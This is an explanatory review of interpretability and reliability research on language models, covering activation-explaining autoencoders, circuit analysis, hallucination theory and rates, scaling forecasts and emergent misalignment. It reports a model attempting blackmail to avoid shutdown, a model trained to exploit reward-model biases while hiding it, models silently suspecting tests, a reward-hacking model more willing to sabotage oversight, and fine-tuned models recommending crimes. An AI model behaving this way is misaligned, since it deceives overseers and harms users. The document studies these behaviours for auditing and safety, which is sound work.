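Natural language autoencoders produce sentences instead of lists of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The measure of success is

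fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the descriptions don't help. The researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, after which scores were typically 0.3 to 0.4. They then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately, and the scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

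The descriptions helped Anthropic find the cause of a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the model replied in Russian, and even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. People had already noticed the behaviour, so the descriptions did not provide a warning.

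### Checking for invented descriptions

The reward does not require a description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, a description that wrongly mentions a particular Korean king may still help the reconstructor rebuild an activation from a text about Korean history.

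Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many errors of this sort by comparing the descriptions with the text the model had been reading. A language model extracted the claims that the text could confirm or refute and judged whether each was correct. One description named a specific historical source, but the text was about Korean historical records in general and did not mention that source. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about names or quotations.

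False claims were common throughout training, and their rate stayed roughly flat even as the reconstructions improved, which supports the critics' argument. The descriptions did become better at revealing information that the researchers expected to find in the activations, though some gains were small. One classification score rose only from 83% to 86%.

The researchers suggest paying more attention to themes than to details. They also suggest paying more attention to claims that recur in the descriptions of several nearby tokens, because those claims were more often true. In another test, they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse by a larger amount on average, but the results were too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

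A verbaliser could also pass information to the reconstructor through a hidden code in its wording. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was probably using the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

A description can also score well by copying the original text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, scored 0.64, against about 0.8 for the full system. The paper doesn't treat this as a major problem at present, because the descriptions still did well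 on its other tests. But the 0.64 result makes a score of 0.8 much weaker evidence of insight into the model.

Claims about the model's thinking are harder to check than claims about the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even a very implausible description false. If a model is reading a recipe and the description mentions dogs, the computation might conceivably involve dogs. This caution is reasonable, but it makes such a description almost impossible to refute by reading it.

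Interventions provide some evidence that these explanations hold up. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyme that it would normally end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description of its activations to mention a mouse instead, used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme then changed about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house". In another test, the model expected a reward for giving even numbers. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. The second result is more persuasive because the edit did not contain the new answer.

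Anthropic also uses the descriptions to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested. The researchers examined 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses showed suspicion in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never stated any suspicion. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as they expected. Critics point out that an activation that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

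The evidence supports the claim that text from natural language autoencoders often contains useful clues about Claude's activations. This is a weaker claim than the one made by Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

### Readable features in a random network

Sparse autoencoders can appear to explain a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on language models with random weights. A language model then described the features, and an automated test scored how well each description fitted. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models.

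Even a random network always turns a given word into the same starting numbers, so one of its features can respond reliably to "Colorado". The description "responds to Colorado" would be correct, but the pattern comes from the text, and the network has learned nothing about Colorado.

The result shows that a good average score for descriptions is not enough evidence that a trained model's features are meaningful, though it doesn't show that they are meaningless. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similar problem with convincing saliency maps. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare their results with a random network and measure whether features represent something more abstract than single words. Interventions also help because they can show that a feature changes a trained model's answer, for example to "Sacramento", which a readable label alone could not guarantee.

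### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same intervention test. Suppose two neurons, A and B, always have the same activation, either 1 or −1, and the network answers "yes" when their sum is positive. If a researcher sets B to its average of 0, A alone still produces the same answers. B alone does too if the researcher sets A to 0. One researcher could therefore report that A is the circuit and another that B is, though the network uses both.

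In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that more than one explanation often fits a network's behaviour. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every possible explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. For example, the rule "exactly one of the two inputs is on" can be read as "either is on, but not both" or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first", and both readings give the same answer for every input.

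Removing a candidate circuit from the network is another test, and it can rule out some of the candidates. In the example with two neurons, removing A leaves every answer unchanged, so A can't be the complete circuit. Removing both neurons destroys the behaviour. This is why Arora and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues, tested circuits both by removing them and by running them alone. Removal can't distinguish between two interpretations that involve exactly the same neurons.

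Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique if it lets people predict and control a behaviour. That standard is sensible if researchers test the explanation on new cases. Many of Drori's circuits failed on sentences unlike those used to find them. Someone who wants to foresee failures needs to know which explanation still holds outside the original test.

Different methods sometimes agree in broad outline. Researchers using circuit tracing found a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin, and so did Arora and colleagues using neuron circuits, although the two groups studied different models. The Jacobian lens has shown similar intermediate steps in newer versions of Claude. This agreement makes it more likely that models take such steps, but it doesn't show exactly which parts of a network carry them out.

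### States that a network never reaches

An intervention shows what a network does after the change, which may be something it never does in normal use. Suppose neuron A determines a model's answer and is either 1 or −1. Neuron B always matches A, but nothing later in the network uses B. Neuron C is always 0 in normal use, though later neurons would respond to it:

output = A + 2C

A researcher thinks the sum of B and C carries the answer, because it always matches the output. To change the sum from −1 to 1 with the smallest possible adjustment, the researcher adds 1 to each. C is now 1, and the output changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1. The intervention seems to confirm the explanation, although B and C never influence the answer in normal use.

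Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this kind of illusion in 2023. Wu and colleagues replied that the proposed definition would also reject some good explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how the interventions were trained and tested. The example above shows that the problem can occur, so the dispute is about how often it does.

Whether an intervention has disturbed a model's judgement matters most when it brings out bad behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When they removed the model's internal directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. As in Anthropic's pre-release test of the same model, removing its awareness that it was being tested may have revealed how it would otherwise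 behave, or may have disturbed its judgement.

Researchers now use several controls for this. They can make an equally large change in a random direction, which should have a similar effect if only the size of the disturbance matters. Gurnee and colleagues used this control in their general tests of the J-space, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their change from "reward" to "penalty" with a random one. Researchers can also check that the model still writes sensibly. In the rhyming experiment it sometimes didn't, producing lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Copying activations from a real run on another prompt is usually safer than inventing new ones, though even this can create a combination that never occurs naturally.

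### Looking for a planted motive

A blind test avoids some of these problems, because investigators have to find a fault without knowing what it is. Gurnee and colleagues' tests on deliberately faulty models were not blind. One model had a hidden motive to exploit known biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and they never appeared in a version without the motive. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among more prominent, harmless words such as "chat" and "assistant".

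The 2025 exercise that Amodei described had used the same kind of model. Three of the four teams found the motive, and the team that failed could only talk to the model. The successful teams could also search its training data, so we can't tell from the result how much access to the model's internals helped them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two kinds of access in 2026, using AI agents as auditors. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained in two stages. The first stage used invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. The second taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it would add chocolate to a recipe because the study claimed that reward models scored this highly. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not know about the earlier exercise. To succeed,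 it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models, not just that it wrote odd recipes.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding natural language autoencoders | Effect of adding sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| none | auditor could find the motive | no reliable improvement |
| pretraining documents only | no improvement | no reliable improvement |
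| all stages of training | higher success rate | no reliable improvement |

Searching the pretraining documents worked well without access to the model's internals, because the auditor soon searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study. When the auditor had data from every training stage, it mostly searched the later stages, where the study did not appear. In a typical success without training data, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that mentioned known biases in reward models. The descriptions did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual biases.

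This is the most direct evidence here that looking inside a model can help find a hidden fault, but the test was not entirely blind. The researchers chose a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not the concept that connected them. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the older rules had undervalued such evidence, but it favoured the method they were testing.

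It is also unclear how much of the descriptions came from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the faulty model, so it had already learned about the fictional study and might have mentioned it from memory. That would still help an auditor find the fault, but it would weaken the evidence that the descriptions report what is in the activations. One solution would be to use a verbaliser from before the fault was introduced. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on an original model reconstructs activations almost as well after that model is trained a little further.

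## Why models fabricate

A fabrication, usually called a hallucination in the literature, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model trained only on true sentences would still make things up. In their first example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

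### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, writing true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a model that is bad at judging statements will also be bad at writing true ones, unless its output differs a lot from the text it learned from.

In the judging task, half of the statements are true ones from the kind of text the model learned from, and half are false ones picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible false statements, the rule is to accept a statement when its probability is above 1/|E|. Then

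share of output that is false ≥ 2 × share misjudged − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of possible true statements. The statements that the model accepts make up some share of ordinary text and some share of the model's own output, and δ is the difference between those two shares.

Suppose a model states the birthdays of 200 people, each equally often. It always gives the correct date for 100 of them, and for the other 100 it assigns all 365 dates the same probability. There are 200 true statements and 200 × 364 = 72,800 false ones. The model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/72,800. It accepts the 100 birthdays it always gets right and correctly rejects every false statement, but it also rejects the other 100 true statements, because each has a probability of 1/73,000. True statements make up half of the test, so the model misclassifies 25% of it. The accepted statements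 make up half of ordinary text and half of the model's output, so δ is 0. The bound on the model's error rate is 2 × 25% − 0.3%, or 49.7%. Its actual error rate is 49.9%.

If the model says "I don't know" for the 100 people whose birthdays it doesn't know, it never states anything false. But ordinary text about birthdays gives the date, and half of this model's output doesn't, so δ rises to 50% and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore shows only that a model can't both imitate ordinary text closely and avoid fabrication if the text is full of facts the model has no way to know.

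Pre-training should bring δ close to zero because it rewards close imitation. If δ is not zero, the model could reduce its prediction error by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together, and training should find such an easy improvement. Post-training can weaken the match between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. They also note that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never fabricate, though it would be a poor language model.

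### Facts that appear once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a simple count estimates how many a model can't know. Kalai and Santosh Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) introduced this result, which is based on an estimator devised by Alan Turing.

Suppose the training text mentions Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and two other people's once each. Two of these ten mentions are of people who appear only once, so by Turing's estimate about two in ten further mentions would be of somebody new. The model can't have learned those birthdays from the text. If it writes about new people as often as ordinary text does, and always gives a date, about 20% of its birthday statements will be false.

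Facts that a model has seen once are used only to help estimate how many facts it has never seen. The model may still memorise the once-seen facts perfectly. The count is of mentions rather than people, and this matters because half of the people in the example appear once.

If *r* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears only once, then with 99% probability

fabrication rate ≥ r − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

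where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for a birthday. The paper's introduction simplifies this to the statement that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should expect at least 20% fabrications. The corrections can matter, though. The third term is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million.

The theorem assumes that the facts are random and independent, that each can be written in only one way, and that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. Many real facts are less random than birthdays. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, so the count would be a poor guide to how often it gets nationalities wrong. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors. That is clearly false, but the assumption makes their bound cautious, because a model can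 repeat errors as well as invent them.

According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 version defined a fact as anything in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that wasn't in Wikipedia. That version also left out prompts. The 2025 version includes prompts and "I don't know" responses, and separates valid statements from errors.

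Missing facts explain only some fabrications. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count even though no fact is missing. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word one letter at a time and got the correct answer, 1. Other errors come from popular misconceptions in the training text, or from questions that nobody could answer with the available computing power, such as what an encrypted message says.

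### Why guessing pays

Models should learn to admit ignorance during post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that models fail to do so because of the way they are tested. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave to a passable answer containing a fabrication.

On such a test, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, which is higher than the score for abstaining. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses when it doesn't know the answer will score higher on average than the one that abstains.

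They propose a penalty for errors, stated in the question itself. The model should answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If its chance of being right is *p*,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't follow from its formula.) A guess that is right 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so the model should answer.

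The arithmetic is sound, and several national exams have used the same idea. But the arithmetic only shows that an incentive exists. Kalai and colleagues counted benchmarks but didn't train one model under each scoring rule to see how much the fabrication rate would change. Developers also choose their own training rewards, which needn't match the scoring of public benchmarks.

Some tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This is the proposed rule with *t* = 0.5, so a guess that is right 60% of the time still gains points on average. The company revised the test in October 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*) and also runs a legal benchmark that gives no credit to work containing a material fabrication,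 even if the work meets every other criterion.

### The familiar-name circuit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used circuit tracing to study what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They found that it declines by default, because one group of features leads it to reply "I don't know" unless something suppresses them. When the question contains a familiar name, other features suppress that group and the model answers. It answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

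To test this, the researchers switched on the known-answer features while the question was about Batkin. The model then claimed that he plays chess.

A model can fabricate without any tampering if a name is familiar but the facts are missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suspect that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default of declining to answer, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* also describes the mechanism as an override that sometimes happens incorrectly.

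The Batkin experiment is good evidence that these features help determine whether Haiku answers. The idea that ordinary fabrications happen when these features misfire is still a hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't show what share of fabrications it would explain.

Experiments on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, provide independent support. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find directions in the model's activations that distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones. Changing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse questions about familiar entities or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The directions also interfered with the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the prompt. The researchers trained the autoencoders on the model from before chat training, but the same directions controlled refusals in the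 chat version. So pre-training probably produces a signal of familiarity that post-training then connects to refusal.

A model can be familiar with a subject and still have the facts wrong. In a later test in Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering it through these features still worked even though the stored fact was wrong.

The circuit and scoring explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If a model fabricates because guessing was rewarded, it may have a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and better scoring could teach it to act on that signal. If it fabricates because a familiar name activates the wrong features, the signal itself is faulty, and a model that tried to abstain at the right times would still make mistakes. The three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave fit both explanations. Kalai and colleagues also cite a more pessimistic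 theory that involves neither tests nor circuits. For broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones, and answering "I don't know" is one way of giving up some of that range.

### How often current models fabricate

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 4.2% for Astra on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It doesn't state whether these are percentages of all questions or only of attempted ones, or whether the models could search the web.

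The numbers were also unstable. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version and setup. That variation is about as large as Astra's whole rate, so the difference between 2% and 4% means little, though Astra did much better than Sol in every version. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained to Forlini that the technical documentation doesn't even give the number of test items.

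That documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. The failure rate is the share of all responses that contain any error. OpenAI expects this rate to be much higher than in ordinary use because the conversations are unusually difficult. OpenAI doesn't say whether the 4.2% comes from this test.

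Artificial Analysis is clearer about what it counts, but it defines the hallucination rate in an unusual way, as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't fully correct, including abstentions. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore got about 22% of all questions wrong, which gives it a hallucination rate of about 69%.

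The same calculation works for other models. The last row comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. On a multilingual set of questions, the model was wrong on 12.1% and unsure on 55.2%. Most of the other figures are calculated from rounded scores, with partial answers counted as not attempted. None of the models could search the web.

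| Model and test | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of attempted questions | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 22% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5, original AA-Omniscience | 37% | 39% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, multilingual questions | 12% | 27% | 18% |

How reliable a model looks depends heavily on which questions are counted. GPT-5.5 got 57% of a set of very hard questions right, the highest accuracy of any model at the time, and gave wrong answers to 86% of the rest instead of declining to answer. *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, by karozieminski, calls it the worst flagship model for citations because of that 86%. For a user deciding how far to trust an answer, the more useful figure is the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong,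 which was 39%.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows little and admits it. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but 15th for avoiding wrong answers.

Models have improved nonetheless. On the original test, OpenAI's best net score rose from 20 for GPT-5.5 in April to 44 for Astra in September. Astra wasn't among the three most accurate models, so its accuracy was at most 65%. That means it got at most about 21% of the questions wrong, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. The October revision removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

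Some changes to a model only affect how readily it declines to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error.

Search helps when a model lacks facts. For the older GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported errors in 5.8% of responses with browsing and 10.9% without. When a search fails, the model has to either guess or state that it doesn't have the answer. In one of OpenAI's tests the search tool was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this about ten times as often as Astra.

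### Flagging doubtful answers

Since models still fabricate, researchers have looked for ways to flag the answers most likely to be false. One is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Simple matching of words would treat "1 January" and "New Year's Day" as different, so a method called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning and then calculates

H = − Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

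where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Kalai's three different birthdays give H = ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. Three identical answers give 0.

This method needs no access to the model's internals and works well for arbitrary facts, because a model that is guessing rarely guesses the same date twice. It works badly when the model is consistently wrong. If eight of ten answers about DEEPSEEK were "2" and two were "3", H would be only 0.50, and the most common answer would still be false. If the model has picked up a popular misconception, its answers might all agree. The method can also wrongly flag questions with several right answers, such as a request for any one paper by a prolific author. Generating ten samples also takes ten times as much computation as generating one.

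A classifier on the model's activations takes less compute to run. It can be a linear probe, like the one that detected harmful requests in Gemma, but trained on answers that people have labelled true or false. According to Kalai and colleagues, earlier research found that activations carry information about whether an answer is correct. But the classifier needs access to those activations, and it may have learned to detect familiarity instead of truth. It would then miss errors like the Karpathy one, in which the name is familiar and the answer is false. Developers should test it on familiar names for which the model lacks the facts, as well as on obscure names.

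The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This can be done with any chatbot, and a user can check the stated confidence over time by seeing whether about 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are right. However, the stated confidence is also generated text, with the same weaknesses as other self-explanations, and ordinary right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. DeepSeek-V3 gave dates for Kalai's birthday even though the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. Mythos Preview chose "unsure" for more than half of the multilingual questions, which suggests that models can do better, but it was still wrong on about a quarter of those it attempted.

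Which detection method to use depends on the kind of error. Repeated sampling suits obscure names and dates, while an activation classifier might catch a consistent error if its training examples included similar ones. The model's stated confidence is useful when nothing else is available. None of these methods checks the answer against the facts, so all of them can miss an error that the model makes confidently every time. Catching that kind of error requires checking the answer against a source outside the model.

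### From a rate to a sentence

Even a good detector of false statements leaves a lot of checking to do. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements and 40 are false. A detector that catches 90% of false statements and wrongly flags 5% of true ones will flag 36 false statements and 48 true ones. More than half of its warnings are wrong, and it misses four false statements.

The statistical theory can predict that about 20% of a model's birthday statements will be false, but not which ones. Someone with the entire training text could check whether a birthday appears in it, but developers rarely publish that text. If the birthday were missing, that would show only that the model had to guess, and guesses are occasionally right.

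Readers can't tell an invented date from a real one by the wording either, because the model learned to imitate text in which people state dates plainly. It writes both in the same form.

Tracing the circuit behind an answer could reveal more, for instance that a name was familiar and that no feature for the requested fact was active. But researchers would have to trace each answer separately and still rule out that the model had stored the fact somewhere they hadn't looked. If the model had learned a falsehood, the trace might look like ordinary recall. In the Karpathy case, people could recognise the fabrication because they already knew who had written the paper.

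Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each of the 20 claims in a biography has an independent 5% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This figure doesn't show which claims are false, so the reader still has to check all 20.

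## Why developers are surprised by their models' behaviour

Developers can estimate how often a model will invent birthdays without knowing which dates it will get wrong. Similarly, they can forecast a model's average prediction error fairly easily, but have more trouble forecasting its success at a particular task. Further training has also repeatedly had side effects that surprised the people who did it.

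### What scale predicts

Developers call the prediction error "loss". It is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. In the earlier example, the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.659 after "The dog chased", so if the text continues with "cat", the loss on that word is 0.42. If it continues with "car", which had a probability of 0.099, the loss is 2.31.

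As developers add data and computing power, the average loss tends to fall along a smooth curve, such as

L = E + A / Cᵃ

where *C* is computing power and developers estimate *E*, *A* and *a* from small models. Suppose A / Cᵃ is 1 for a small model and falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in computing power. It will be about 0.51 after a thousandfold increase, and the developer can forecast this before paying for the large model.

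Performance on single tasks is less regular. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), it improves steadily on some tasks as models grow, stops improving on others, and gets worse on a few. Part of the irregularity comes from how people score the tasks. If an answer needs ten tokens and each is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *q*¹⁰. As *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of right answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who looks only at whole answers would see almost no success and then what looks like a sudden new ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that better measures remove some of the irregularity but not all of it.

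*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-analysed existing data and found that task performance plotted against loss, after a suitable transformation, closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely.

*Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pre-training data stays the same, even if the model's size or architecture changes. A developer who changes the data for a new model therefore can't rely on that relationship to forecast what the model will be able to do.

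Forecasts can also improve without anyone understanding the model better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a neural network that learned to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its loss on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it worked on families of models that were not in its training data. Its forecasts are accurate enough to be useful for planning, but the network is itself opaque, and it forecasts accuracy on existing tests. It doesn't predict which questions the model will get wrong, or what the model will do in situations that no test covers.

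### Insecure code and unrelated harm

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a behaviour of this kind by accident. They fine-tuned several models, which means they trained them a little further, on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when asked about unrelated subjects, they sometimes argued for enslaving humans or gave malicious advice. Betley's team named this emergent misalignment.

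*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. In one control, models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so the cause wasn't simply further training on code. In a second, models trained on insecure code didn't become misaligned either when the examples presented the code as educational. The second control is more informative because it suggests that the misalignment came from what the insecure code implied about whoever was writing it.

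In a larger replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) estimated the rates of misaligned answers. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and compared them with versions trained on good advice in the same field. They asked each model eight open-ended questions from Betley's team, 30 times per question. A language model graded the 240 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and the researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

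Between 16.7% and 35% of the answers from the badly trained models were misaligned. The rate for the comparison models never exceeded 0.42%, or one answer in 240. The test had only eight questions, and Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that it is unrealistic and sensitive to details such as the thresholds. Those details could change the rates, but they are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

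Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had already found that the effect isn't specific to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they produced it by training models on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and people are less likely to notice it in training data.

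### A character from pre-training

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each had become. They then tested 1,000 candidates by adding each feature's direction to the original model's activations and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models. Ten features strongly increased misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted.

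The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. The proposed explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens an unpleasant character because doing so makes the bad advice more probable, and the model also picks up the character's other habits.

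A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model initially treats a malicious assistant as 1,000 times less likely than a helpful one, and a malicious assistant is 50 times more likely to put a security hole in someone's code. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50, so after three answers they are 50³ / 1,000, or 125 to 1. If the user has asked for insecure code to use in a class, a helpful assistant would write it too, so the odds don't change. This would account for the result of the educational control. Real training adjusts weights and doesn't calculate odds, so the example is only an analogy.

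The explanation is also incomplete. Different training data led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of any single feature. For instance, strengthening the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but didn't make it state more falsehoods.

### Whether the explanation predicts new cases

In OpenAI's study, the activation of the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The researchers had picked the feature by studying many of the same models, which makes this result weaker evidence. A model that had learned to cheat on coding problems provided a better test. It scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but the feature was more active than before, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

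The explanation also held up in models from other developers. In all four that Vetter and colleagues studied, training on bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation. Strengthening one feature directly in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features from the same candidate lists had almost no effect. However, the features that changed most in training weren't generally the ones with the strongest effects, so ranking features by change alone would be a poor way to find the cause.

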